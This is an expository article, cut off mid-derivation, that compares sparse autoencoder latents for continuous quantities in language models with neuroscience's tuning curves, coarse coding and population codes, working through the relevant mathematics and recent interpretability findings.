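# Tuning Curves and Coarse Coding as Readings of Sparse Autoencoder Latents

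## Sparse dictionaries and features that vary continuously

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few items from a very long learned list. The items are called latents, and the list is called a dictionary. Many latents respond to something that is either present or absent, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. For a quantity that varies by degrees, such as the number of characters so far in a line of text or the year a passage refers to, a dictionary often contains a family of latents. Each latent in the family responds to a limited range of values, and the ranges overlap.

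Neuroscientists have long known of nerve cells that respond this way. They plot a cell's average activity against the value of a stimulus and call the plot a tuning curve. They often treat many broadly tuned cells as jointly representing the value, an idea known as coarse coding. Some researchers read families of SAE latents in the same way. Others think the overlap between the latents' ranges has more to do with how SAEs work than with how language models work.

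### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a list of numbers called the activation vector, typically a few thousand entries long. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and later layers must read the results of earlier layers from it.

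Researchers usually assume that each concept has a direction, and that a model's activation vector is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern form of this idea to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, though the intuition is older. In word embeddings from a decade earlier, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Models can also use superposition, which means holding more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. This works as long as few concepts are present at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular.

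The survey distinguishes the strong claim that all features are directions from the weak claim that some are. Counterexamples to the strong claim include days and months arranged in circles, numbers in spirals, and, in one older type of network, token positions in concentric shells. The weak claim is unlikely to be wrong, but it gives little information about any particular feature, and SAEs rely on something closer to the strong claim.

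### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give the standard equations. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries, and let the dictionary have $N$ latents, with $N$ usually much larger than $d$. The encoder computes the latents' activations,

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_e\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e),$$

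and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them,

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d.$$

Training adjusts the two matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the two bias vectors to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda S(\mathbf{f}).$$

Each latent therefore has two directions, a row of $W_e$ and a column of $W_d$. The encoder takes the dot product of the row with $\mathbf{x}$, adds the bias, and applies the nonlinearity $\sigma$. The column is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

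The nonlinearity makes latents inactive by setting their activations to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, does this to negative values. The dictionaries in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) use two variants. JumpReLU zeroes any activation below a threshold learned separately for each latent, and TopK zeroes all but the $k$ largest activations.

The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. In the second, $S$ is either the sum of the latent activations or the number of nonzero latents, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes $S$. The loss does not depend on what the language model does with $\mathbf{x}$ afterwards. The reconstruction is never exact, and an experimenter who manipulates latents cannot change the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

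Crosscoders and transcoders are variants of the SAE with different inputs and outputs. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers together. A transcoder predicts the output of a model's MLP, the block of neurons inside each layer, from the MLP's input.

### Why some quantities trace a curve

An obvious way for a model to represent a count from 1 to 150 is along a single direction, with larger counts further along it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) looked for this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the number of characters since the last line break. A linear regression on the residual stream predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the average activations for each count did not lie along a single direction. They formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. The regression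 still worked because the curve advances along one axis as the count increases, and a regression only has to find such an axis.

Gurnee and colleagues also explain why a straight line would work badly. The model can tell 41 from 42 despite noise only if the vectors for neighbouring counts are some minimum distance apart. With 150 counts in a row, the last vector would have to be far longer than the first, but transformers repeatedly normalise the lengths of their vectors. Giving every count its own perpendicular dimension would solve this problem but require 150 dimensions. The compromise is a curve in a few dimensions, along which the vectors have similar lengths but different directions.

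There is also an explanation that starts from the text and not from the model's needs. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, begin with how often pairs of words occur near each other. For months, they find, this depends almost entirely on the interval between the two, so that March relates to May much as August relates to October. Simple word-embedding models learn from nothing except such pair statistics, and for these the geometry follows by proof. Place the months at positions $x$ running once around the year from −1 to 1, and let co-occurrence fall off exponentially over a distance $\sigma$. Up to a constant factor, the embedding of the word at $x$ is then

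$$[a_1\cos \pi x,\; a_1\sin \pi x,\; a_2\cos 2\pi x,\; a_2\sin 2\pi x,\; \dots], \qquad a_n \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}.$$

The first two coordinates trace a circle. Later pairs, which have smaller amplitudes and higher frequencies, add ripples to it. A sequence with two ends, such as the years of history, gives an open rippled curve. The predicted shapes matched those in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of a large language model. In the embeddings, the month circle remained even after the researchers deleted every sentence in which two months appeared together, because many other words also vary with the season.

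Curves are therefore to be expected, but a model may not use every point along one, and the best-known example is poor evidence that it does. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and reported that phrases for early or late in the day shifted a day's representation toward its neighbour. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the observation in Llama-3.1-8B with explicit clock times. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between adjacent days, and phrases about the weather produced shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours.

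Steering around the whole ring of days early in the network changed the output little near each day and quickly between days. This looks like seven separate states arranged in a circle. The result covers a concept with only seven values, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Still, anyone can fit a smooth curve through seven points, so character counts or years are safer examples of features that vary continuously.

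### Feature manifolds and tiling

The curve or surface that activations trace as a continuous quantity varies is a feature manifold. Michaud and colleagues fit it into the sum-of-features picture by writing

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i \mathbf{S}_i\mathbf{f}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{S}_i$ contains the axes of a small subspace and $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a position within that subspace, equal to zero whenever feature $i$ is absent. For an ordinary feature the subspace is a single line. For a manifold it has two or more dimensions, and $\mathbf{f}_i$ moves along a curve or surface inside it.

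Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), thinks features that vary continuously are compatible with linear representations, provided that features still add together and that scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity. Each point on the curve then lies on a ray from the origin. Moving along the ray makes the feature stronger or weaker, and moving to a different ray changes the value. A manifold in this sense is a continuous collection of infinitely many one-dimensional features. Olah leaves open whether some small set of rays is a privileged basis, a particularly natural way to divide up the curve. Much of the later disagreement over tuned latents is about this question, because a dictionary contains a finite set of directions whether or not the model has such a basis.

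The sparsity penalty pushes the autoencoder toward using many latents for a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues explain why for a feature that spans a plane, such as a circle. A few latents whose directions span the plane could rebuild every point, but several of them would have to be active together nearly all the time, which the penalty discourages. With many latents pointing at different parts of the circle, one or two near a given point can rebuild it.

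Michaud and colleagues observed this tiling without a language model, in ReLU SAEs trained on points from a circle in a plane. Each latent covered an arc, and adding latents kept lowering the loss, up to dozens of them. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile and extra latents soon stopped helping, so tiling depends on the shape of the data as well as on the penalty.

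Latents tile a manifold when each responds to one part of it and together they cover the whole. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, one latent fires when the line so far is between 35 and 55 characters long, and its neighbour fires between 45 and 65. If only the first is active, the line is probably around 40 characters long. If both are active, it is around 50, and their relative strengths narrow the estimate further.

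*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes capture and two forms of tiling as ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold, so the same few latents are active at every point and only their strengths change. In shattering, the first form of tiling, nearly separate sets of latents cover different parts of the manifold. In dilution, the second, the sets overlap heavily, with many redundant latents active at once and no compact group that accounts for the whole manifold.

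### How to measure a tuning curve

The measurement is simple. Choose a variable, collect inputs for which its value is known, sort them into bins by that value, and average the latent's activation within each bin. For latent $j$ and bin $b$, with $X_b$ the set of inputs in the bin,

$$T_j(b) = \frac{1}{|X_b|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X_b} f_j(\mathbf{x}).$$

Plotted against $b$, this is the tuning curve. The range of values over which the latent is active is its receptive field.

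Gurnee and colleagues needed text in which the count varied in a known way. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at word boundaries, using line widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. They then computed every latent's average activation at each count and kept the latents with smooth profiles and large differences between counts. That filter is sensible, but the smoothness of the remaining curves is partly a product of the selection, because latents with ragged responses to the count were excluded.

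The researcher's choice of variable matters more. Three of the latents in the same study fire over roughly the same stretch of a line, from 20 to 45 characters, so they look like duplicates when plotted against the character count. Plotting them against line width shows that one fires at all widths, another fires more on wide lines, and the third fires more near the end of the line.

Bhalla and colleagues found latents in Llama-3.1-8B that respond to the final digit of a year, so they fire on one year in every ten. The tuning curve of such a latent has a row of peaks when plotted against the year, and would have a single peak when plotted against the digit. It would be odd to call only one of these its real tuning. Each point on a tuning curve is also an average, so a medium value can mean that the latent fires moderately on all the inputs in a bin, or strongly on half of them and not at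 all on the rest.

### Describing a representation and describing a computation

A set of tuning curves can show that the activations of a family of latents vary with a quantity. It takes separate evidence to show that the model relies on those latents when it uses the quantity, although people often infer this from the tuning curves alone.

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, the safety organisation Apollo Research distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the statistics of the vectors at some layer, from features of the model, which the model uses in its own computations. Its example is a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents might cut the curve into 500 small segments and reconstruct it very well, while the later layers might work with 100 directions, spaced coarsely along most of the curve and finely where precision matters. Both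 sets would describe the curve, but only the set of 100 would describe what the model does with it, and the activations alone would not reveal which set that is. Transcoders and crosscoders use activations from more than one layer, which should help, though Apollo Research doubts that their standard versions handle every case of this kind.

The example is hypothetical, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which a model's computation does not follow the shape of its representation. When Llama-3.1-8B is asked questions such as which month comes six months after August, it represents the months in a circle but does not find the answer by moving around it. Engels and colleagues had concluded from their own interventions that such circles were the basic unit of computation in tasks like this one.

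Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using a general mechanism for adding ordinary numbers, and that later layers convert 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the internal state from the month question into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. A twelve-month circle can't distinguish 14 from 2, so this result is hard to reconcile with the natural guess that the model adds by stepping around the circle. The model does represent the months in a circle, but it doesn't use that circle for the addition.

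A description is faithful here if its parts correspond to what the model computes with, so that changing a part changes the model's behaviour as the description predicts. Neither reconstruction error nor a tuning curve can test for this.

Researchers interpret the same overlapping tuning curves in one of three ways. Gurnee and colleagues think that the tuned latents may describe the model's code, and that the curve they tile is an equivalent but simpler description. Bhalla and colleagues think that the manifold is the real unit, and that the tiles result from fitting it with a dictionary built for single directions. Others look for tuning in the network's own neurons, which take part in the computation whether or not anyone trains a dictionary, and treat SAE latents as a stand-in for those neurons.

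## Coarse coding, population codes and radial basis functions

The terms in this debate are decades older than sparse autoencoders. "Coarse coding" comes from connectionism, the study of networks of simple, neuron-like units. "Population code" comes from recordings of nerve cells, and "radial basis function" from the mathematics of fitting smooth functions to data. All three describe sets of overlapping bumps, but people introduced them to solve different problems, so an argument for one does not always apply to another.

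In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) say the simplest way for a network to represent things is to give each one its own unit, which they call a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

One advantage of coarse coding is generalization. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of the same units are active for "gorilla", so the network will also predict that gorillas like onions. Similarly, what a network learns about a count of 40 carries over to 41 if the two counts activate nearly the same units.

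Coarse coding is a distributed representation for things that vary continuously, such as the position of a dot or the angle of an edge. Hinton and colleagues show that giving units broader ranges often does not make the representation blurrier.

### Why broad fields can be more accurate

Suppose a network has 100 units, each either on or off, and must represent where a dot lies in a square. It could use 50 units for horizontal intervals and 50 for vertical ones, which gives a grid of 50 by 50 positions. This works for one dot, but with two dots, two units in each group are on, and the pattern doesn't show which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. Connectionists call this the binding problem. Giving each small region of the square its own unit solves it, but 100 units give a grid of only 10 by 10. In $k$ dimensions, the accuracy of this local scheme grows only as the $k$th root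 of the number of units.

Now replace the small regions with large circles, scattered at random so that they overlap, and let each unit be on whenever the dot is inside its circle. Hinton and colleagues measure accuracy by moving the dot along a straight line and counting the different on-off patterns that appear. The pattern changes every time the dot crosses the edge of a circle, so the count is about twice the number of circles that the line passes through. The line passes through a circle if the circle's centre lies within one radius of the line. In a plane, those centres fill a strip whose width is proportional to the radius $r$. In $k$ dimensions they fill a cylinder of fixed length whose cross-section is proportional to $r^{k-1}$. With $n$ units, the accuracy $a$ is therefore

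$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}.$$

If the square is one metre wide and the 100 circles have a radius of 10 centimetres, a line across the square passes through about 20 circles and crosses about 40 boundaries. Doubling the radius doubles the crossings to about 80. The local scheme distinguishes 10 positions along the same line. The benefit grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an edge segment in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to specify. Doubling the radius makes its code 32 times as accurate, since $2^5 = 32$.

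The gain comes from using each unit more often. A unit that is on half the time carries one bit of information, while one that is on 1% of the time carries about 0.08 bits. A single broad unit indicates the position only roughly, but the set of active units narrows it to the small region where all their circles overlap.

Hinton and colleagues thus recommend broad units because they are active often, and an SAE's sparsity penalty discourages them for the same reason.

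### When coarse codes fail

Coarse coding breaks down when several nearby values are present at once. If many dots crowd together, each unit's circular field contains several of them, and many different arrangements of dots activate the same units. Hinton and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and resolution. A coarse code can locate an isolated dot very precisely but is bad at separating neighbours. Their rule of thumb is that the fields should be about as wide as the usual distance between values that are present together.

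This is not a problem for the number of characters in a line, because a token position has only one such count. It is more likely to be a problem for years, because a passage can compare 1914 with 1918, and a family of latents with fields twenty years wide would respond to the pair much as it responds to a single year between them.

Coarse coding is also limited by whatever reads the code. Neighbouring values activate nearly the same units, so they have nearly the same effect on a reader that simply adds up the effects of the active units. For such a reader, coarse coding works only where the right response to a value is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. Hinton and colleagues think this is nearly always true of spatial tasks at a fine enough scale. It isn't true of a rule that allows 80 characters and forbids 81. Hinton and colleagues also point out that a coarse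 code is useless if the network has to convert it back into narrowly tuned units before using it.

Coarse codes also tend to get coarser as they interact. Hinton and colleagues suspected that units would have to inhibit one another to prevent this, and left the question to further research.

The same idea works without a continuous space. A unit can stand for any useful set of items, and the active units then identify the one item that belongs to all their sets. A latent for years ending in 7 and a latent for the 1980s would together identify 1987, although neither is narrowly tuned to that year.

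### Tuned cells in the brain

Many nerve cells have the kind of tuning this argument requires. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to bars of light, and each responds most strongly at one orientation, called its preferred value. Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2003), in *Inference and Computation with Population Codes*, illustrate these cells with bell-shaped tuning curves that have a standard deviation of 15 degrees and peaks spaced evenly around the circle. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Spacing and width can vary. For example, cells tuned to number have wider fields for larger numbers. Overlapping tuning also occurs in artificial networks, for instance among the curve-detecting neurons of image classifiers.

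A population can be very small. A cricket senses air currents from approaching predators with four cells, whose preferred directions are about 90 degrees apart. Pouget and colleagues describe the average firing rate of cell $a$ for wind from direction $s$ as

$$f_a(s) = r_a^{\max}\,[\cos(s - s_a)]_+,$$

where $s_a$ is the cell's preferred direction, $r_a^{\max}$ is its highest firing rate, and the brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, as ReLU does. Each cell responds to half of all possible directions. Even so, and even though the cells are noisy, their joint activity gives the wind direction to within a few degrees.

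A cell may respond to variables besides the ones we know about. Zemel, Dayan and Pouget (1998), in *Probabilistic Interpretation of Population Codes*, call this a major caveat for almost all work on the subject, including their own. For example, many motion-sensitive cells in the middle temporal area of a monkey's brain also respond to how far away the moving object is, so a weak response might mean that either the direction or the distance is not the one the cell prefers. The latents of Claude 3.5 Haiku that depend on both character count and line width are ambiguous in the same way.

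### Reading a value from a population

The simplest way to decode a population is to average the units' preferred values, giving more weight to the more active units. If unit $i$ prefers the value $x_i$ and has activity $r_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i r_i x_i}{\sum_i r_i}.$$

For example, three units that prefer 30, 40 and 50 might have activities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The weighted sum is $6 + 36 + 25 = 67$, and dividing it by the total activity of 1.6 gives an estimate of about 41.9. The most active unit alone would give 40, and the activity of its neighbours raises the estimate by almost two.

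Zemel and colleagues show when this average agrees with Bayesian inference. Suppose that the tuning curves are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, that every value was equally likely beforehand, and that the preferred values are dense enough for the total expected activity to be the same everywhere. Suppose also that each unit's spike count varies independently according to a Poisson distribution. Bayes' rule then gives a Gaussian distribution over the value, centred on the weighted average. The assumption about total activity fails near the end of the range. The estimate also can never fall outside the range of the preferred values, so the three units above could not give a count of 25.

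A plain average also fails for directions, since the average of 350 and 10 degrees is 180. The population vector avoids this by treating each preferred direction as an arrow and adding the arrows. Pouget and colleagues credit the method to Apostolos Georgopoulos and collaborators, who used it on the motor cortex of monkeys. The monkeys reached from a central button to one of eight targets around it in three dimensions. Of 282 cells, 224 had firing rates that fitted the equation

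$$d(\mathbf{M}) = b + k\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the movement $\mathbf{M}$ and the cell's preferred direction, and $b$ and $k$ are constants for that cell. None was sharply tuned to just one or two neighbouring targets. To decode a movement, the researchers multiplied each cell's preferred direction $\mathbf{C}_i$ by the change in its firing rate from its offset $b_i$, and added up the results:

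$$\mathbf{P}(\mathbf{M}) = \sum_i \bigl(d_i(\mathbf{M}) - b_i\bigr)\,\mathbf{C}_i.$$

The sum pointed close to the direction in which the monkey actually moved its arm.

An SAE's decoder uses almost the same formula, with decoder directions in place of preferred directions. Researchers designed the decoder to add latents' contributions, so overlapping latents always combine into a joint estimate when the SAE reconstructs an activation vector. The monkey result was a discovery because nobody had designed the cells to be added up. Latents, by contrast, are trained to produce an accurate sum, so their doing so is weak evidence about how the language model represents anything.

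Even in the brain, an experimenter's ability to decode a value doesn't show that the brain decodes it. Zemel and colleagues make this point about an experiment that recovered a rat's position in a room from the activity of 25 place cells. Later stages of the rat's brain may not decode the position at all. Pouget and colleagues go further and argue that the brain almost never has a reason to extract an explicit value, because it can compute directly with the population's activity.

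Comparing two nearby values is a simple example. To decide whether an orientation is slightly above or slightly below $s^*$, a reader can multiply each unit's activity by a weight, add up the products and check the sign of the total. For independent Poisson noise, the best weights are

$$w_a = \frac{f_a'(s^*)}{f_a(s^*)},$$

the slope of each tuning curve divided by its height. The unit that prefers exactly $s^*$ gets a weight of zero. Its tuning curve is flat at the peak, so its activity hardly changes when the value moves a little in either direction. The useful units are the ones whose curves are rising or falling at $s^*$. Human and animal performance on fine discrimination fits this pattern of weights, according to Pouget and colleagues.

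A reader of this kind can make a sharp decision from broad units because it thresholds the sum at zero. This suggests that removing the most active latent could be a poor test of whether a model uses a family of latents to tell 41 from 42, because the latents on either side of it may matter more.

### Fisher information and a different count

Counting edges works for noiseless units that are either on or off. For noisy units with graded responses, the usual measure is Fisher information, which describes how well a population's activity distinguishes two very close values. Its inverse is a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate of the value.

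Suppose the units have Gaussian tuning curves with width $\sigma$ and an expected spike count of $F$ at the peak, in a space with $D$ dimensions, and that their noise is independent and Poisson. The Fisher information about the first coordinate $s_1$ is a sum over units of the squared slope divided by the variance:

$$I = \sum_i \frac{(\partial f_i/\partial s_1)^2}{f_i} = \sum_i \frac{(s_1 - c_{i1})^2}{\sigma^4}\,f_i(\mathbf{s}),$$

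where $c_{i1}$ is the first coordinate of unit $i$'s preferred value. If there are $\eta$ units in each unit of volume and they lie close together compared with $\sigma$, an integral can replace the sum, and the result is

$$I \approx \eta F\,(2\pi)^{D/2}\,\sigma^{D-2}.$$

Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski published this scaling rule in 1999. Its exponent is $D-2$, where the edge count has $k-1$. Both calculations include the extra units that respond when fields are wider, but they treat the individual unit differently. An on-off unit has a perfectly sharp edge however large its circle is, so only the number of edges near the dot matters, and that number grows like the surface of the field. A unit with a bell-shaped curve has no edge, and widening its field makes its slope shallower, so a small change in the value affects it less. The number of responding units grows as $\sigma^D$ while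 the squared slope of each shrinks as $1/\sigma^2$, so their product scales as $\sigma^{D-2}$.

The table shows the effect of doubling the width of every field while keeping the number of units the same. The last column gives the smallest possible standard error, one over the square root of the Fisher information.

| Dimensions | Distinct on-off patterns along a line | Fisher information | Smallest standard error |
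|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | × 0.5 | × 1.41 |
| 2 | × 2 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 3 | × 4 | × 2 | × 0.71 |
| 6 | × 32 | × 16 | × 0.25 |

Adding units also helps less when they are noisy. Doubling the number of on-off units doubles the number of distinct patterns, but halving the error of a noisy population takes four times as many units.

The Fisher result depends on its assumption about noise. *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves* (Pouget et al., 1999) concludes that neither narrow nor wide tuning is better in general, because the answer depends on how noise is correlated across units. Summing the responses of many units partly cancels independent noise but may not cancel shared noise.

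That warning is relevant to SAE latents. The encoder is deterministic, so the "noise" comes from its inputs. Two inputs with the same character count produce different activations because the rest of the text differs. All the latents are computed from the same activation vector, so such a difference can push several neighbouring latents up or down together. A calculation that treats them as independent noisy cells could therefore be quite wrong about the best width.

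### Quantities with only one dimension

For a one-dimensional quantity, such as a character count or a year, the edge count gives no reason to use broad fields, because $r^{k-1}$ becomes $r^0 = 1$. On a line, each unit covers an interval with two ends, so $n$ units have $2n$ ends. A value that moves along the whole line passes all of them, whether the intervals are short or long.

Some overlap helps a little. Intervals that sit end to end share their boundaries, so $n$ of them distinguish only $n$ stretches of the line. Shifting the ends so that no two coincide gives up to about twice as many, but widening the intervals further adds nothing. The two neighbouring Haiku latents overlap between 45 and 55 characters, so they distinguish three stretches instead of two.

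In one dimension, with independent noise, doubling the width of the fields halves the Fisher information. But fields much narrower than the spacing between them would leave gaps where no unit responds, so the best width is roughly the spacing between neighbours. Fields of that width still overlap, but much less than the classical argument favours in higher dimensions.

The classical case for coarse coding therefore does not explain why a dictionary would cover one scalar with a family of broad latents. The case is stronger if the latents are tuned to two quantities together. Some of the Haiku latents vary with both character count and line width, and in two dimensions the edge count favours broader fields, though the Fisher calculation favours neither broad nor narrow ones. Hinton and colleagues also allow activity to have more than two levels, as long as its precision is limited, because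 a single perfectly precise unit could store any amount of information. A latent's activation is a decimal number with many digits, and neither formula shows how much of that precision the language model could use.

Broad tuning for a single quantity may still be useful to a network. It helps the network generalize between neighbouring values, and tuned units make some calculations much easier.

### Radial basis functions

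A radial basis function is a function whose output depends only on the distance between its input and a fixed centre. The usual choice is a Gaussian, which is highest at the centre and falls off equally in every direction. A radial basis function network has one layer of such units and adds up their outputs with adjustable weights:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i c_i\, G(\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{t}_i\|).$$

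Here $\mathbf{t}_i$ is the centre of unit $i$, $G$ is the shared function of distance, and $c_i$ is the weight. The centres work like stored examples. The network compares its input with each centre, and the closest centres have the most influence on the output.

Moody and Darken (1989), in *Fast Learning in Networks of Locally-Tuned Processing Units*, proposed networks of this type for classification and function approximation. They first considered adjusting all the parameters to reduce the output error, but chose a faster hybrid in which an unsupervised procedure places the units where the data are and supervised learning sets the output weights. Only a few units respond to any given input, which also saves computation. Wettschereck and Dietterich add that once the centres are in place, finding the weights is a linear problem with a direct solution.

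Tomaso Poggio and Federico Girosi gave such networks a mathematical justification. Suppose someone has $N$ examples, each with an input $\mathbf{x}_i$ and a correct output $d_i$, and wants a function that fits them without being needlessly jagged. One way is to minimize

$$H[f] = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(d_i - f(\mathbf{x}_i)\bigr)^2 + \lambda\,\|Pf\|^2,$$

where $P$ measures roughness, for instance through the second derivative, and $\lambda$ sets how much roughness counts. The best function turns out to be a weighted sum of copies of a single function, one centred on each example. If the measure of roughness treats all directions alike, the copies are radial. Certain measures give Gaussians and others give different shapes. Overlapping bumps are thus the solution to a specific problem, which is to learn a smooth function from scattered examples. In practice a network can use far fewer centres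 than examples and adjust their positions during training.

An SAE similarly places its latents by fitting the data without labels, and each latent in a tuned family responds near some part of the curve. But its encoder takes a dot product with the activation vector rather than measuring a distance. A latent's activation keeps growing as the vector gets longer in the same direction, while a Gaussian unit's output falls as the input moves past its centre. So the term "radial basis function" can only describe how a latent behaves along the curve.

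### Computing with tuned units

Tuned units are useful to a network because a weighted sum of them can produce functions that a weighted sum of the original quantity cannot. Suppose a network needs to compute how far a count is from 40, in either direction. If a single unit holds the count $s$ as a number, a linear reader can compute only $as + b$, a straight line, and no straight line is low at 40 and high on both sides. With units tuned to 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, the reader can give the unit at 40 a weight of 0, its neighbours 10, and the outer two 20, which produces a slightly rounded V. In general, if each unit's weight equals the desired output at its preferred value, the sum will follow the desired function, apart from some smoothing over the width of the tuning curves.

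Pouget and Sejnowski (1997), in *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions*, applied this to how a monkey's brain computes an object's direction relative to the head. That direction is the object's position on the retina plus the position of the eyes in the head. With two numbers, this is simple addition, but the brain must turn bell-shaped responses to retinal position into bell-shaped responses to the sum. Addition isn't enough for this, because a bell-shaped function of the sum is not a linear function of the two positions.

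Their simulation used 121 units, one for each pairing of 11 retinal positions with 11 eye positions. Each unit multiplied a Gaussian function of retinal position by a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of eye position. Real cells in the parietal cortex behave similarly. The place on the retina that excites them stays fixed, but the strength of their response changes as the eyes move. After training on 441 combinations of the two positions, a weighted sum of the units approximated a head-centred response to within 3% on average. A different weighted sum of the same units gave an eye-centred response, so the population represented the object in both frames of reference at once.

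A set of tuned units can do this only if the responses to the two variables interact. Units that add a Gaussian of retinal position to a sigmoid of eye position fail, because any weighted sum of them is still one function of retinal position plus another function of eye position. Pouget and Sejnowski estimate that at least 71% of the parietal cells that other researchers had tested show the required interaction. Pure cosine tuning also fails, because it is linear in the components of the vector it represents, so a weighted sum of cosine-tuned units gives only linear functions of that vector. Pouget and colleagues make the same point about the cricket, whose four cells represent wind direction efficiently but cannot support this kind of computation. A full basis needs many more units, in principle one for every combination of preferred values.

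This benefit depends on the reader receiving the units' activities. A cell in the brain receives separate signals from the tuned cells that connect to it, but later layers of a language model receive the residual stream, not the latents. A linear readout of the residual stream is a linear function of the activation vector, however many latents are used to describe that vector. The character-count curve in Haiku lies mostly in six dimensions, so a linear readout of that part of the residual stream can produce only about six independent functions of the count. A dictionary with more than six latents along the curve provides more functions, but the extra ones come from the SAE's own nonlinearity. If tuned units give the model a basis for computing, they should be among the parts of the model that apply a nonlinearity, such as its neurons.

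### Populations and uncertainty

A population can also represent how sure the system is. Under the assumptions that justify the weighted average, Zemel and colleagues show that the distribution over the value has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i r_i}.$$

Suppose the three units that prefer 30, 40 and 50 have tuning curves with a standard deviation of 10 and fire 2, 9 and 5 spikes. The estimate is again 41.9, and its standard deviation is 2.5. If all three fire twice as much, the estimate stays the same because it depends only on their relative activity, but its standard deviation falls to about 1.8 because a higher total spike count makes the estimate more certain.

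This makes it easy to combine evidence. If a second population with the same tuning fires 4 spikes, all from its unit at 50, adding the two populations unit by unit gives 20 spikes with a weighted average of 43.5. Bayes' rule gives the same result for two independent sources of evidence with those strengths. In later work on probabilistic population codes, Pouget and others showed that optimal inference also reduces to addition for a broader class of Poisson-like noise.

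Zemel and colleagues were more interested in what this scheme cannot do. A rat that is unsure whether it is in one place or another should, plausibly, have active place cells for both. If units at 30 and 70 are equally active, the standard calculation gives an estimate of 50, where no unit is active at all. The calculated distribution always has a single peak, and it can never be wider than the tuning curves. An alternative they discuss attaches a small distribution $\psi_i(x)$ to each unit and adds these up in proportion to activity:

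$$\hat{P}(x) = \sum_i \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}\,\psi_i(x).$$

Two active groups of units now give two peaks. But dividing by the total activity discards the information about confidence that the total could carry, so the total has to be kept and interpreted separately, for example as the probability that the object is present.

Two separated groups of active units mean "probably in the middle" under one scheme and "here or there" under the other, and only the behaviour of whatever reads the activity could settle which is right. The same choice arises for a family of year latents when two distant members are active together. Olah's picture of a feature manifold, in which a longer vector on the same ray means a stronger feature, resembles the use of total activity to represent confidence, but how strongly a passage is about 1914 is different from how likely it is to be about 1914.

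### What a coarse code should show

If a family of tuned cells or latents is a coarse code in the full sense, researchers should be able to find the following.

1. The units overlap. Most values activate several units, and each unit responds to many values. A family in which one unit hands over to the next with hardly any overlap is closer to a local representation, even if its tuning curves look smooth.

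2. Decoding several units together gives a more accurate value than the most active unit does alone. For latents, this needs a test on the quantity itself, with inputs that played no part in fitting the decoder. Good reconstruction of the activation vector is not enough, since SAE training rewards it directly.

3. Some later part of the system uses the population. In the example with activities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, raising the last one to 0.9 moves the estimate from 41.9 to 43.5, although the unit at 40 has not changed. If the system reads the units by weighted average, its behaviour should shift as it would for a count about 1.6 higher. Other ways of reading the population predict different shifts, but in all of them the weaker neighbours should affect the result.

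## How a thresholded direction becomes a tuning curve

A latent can have a smooth tuning curve with a single peak even if the language model contains no tuned unit. This requires only that the activations lie along a bend and that the encoder has a threshold. The arithmetic is simplest when the activations lie on a circle.

### One latent on a circle

Suppose a model represents the time of day as an angle $\theta$, and the relevant part of its activation vector is the point

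$$\mathbf{x} = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta).$$

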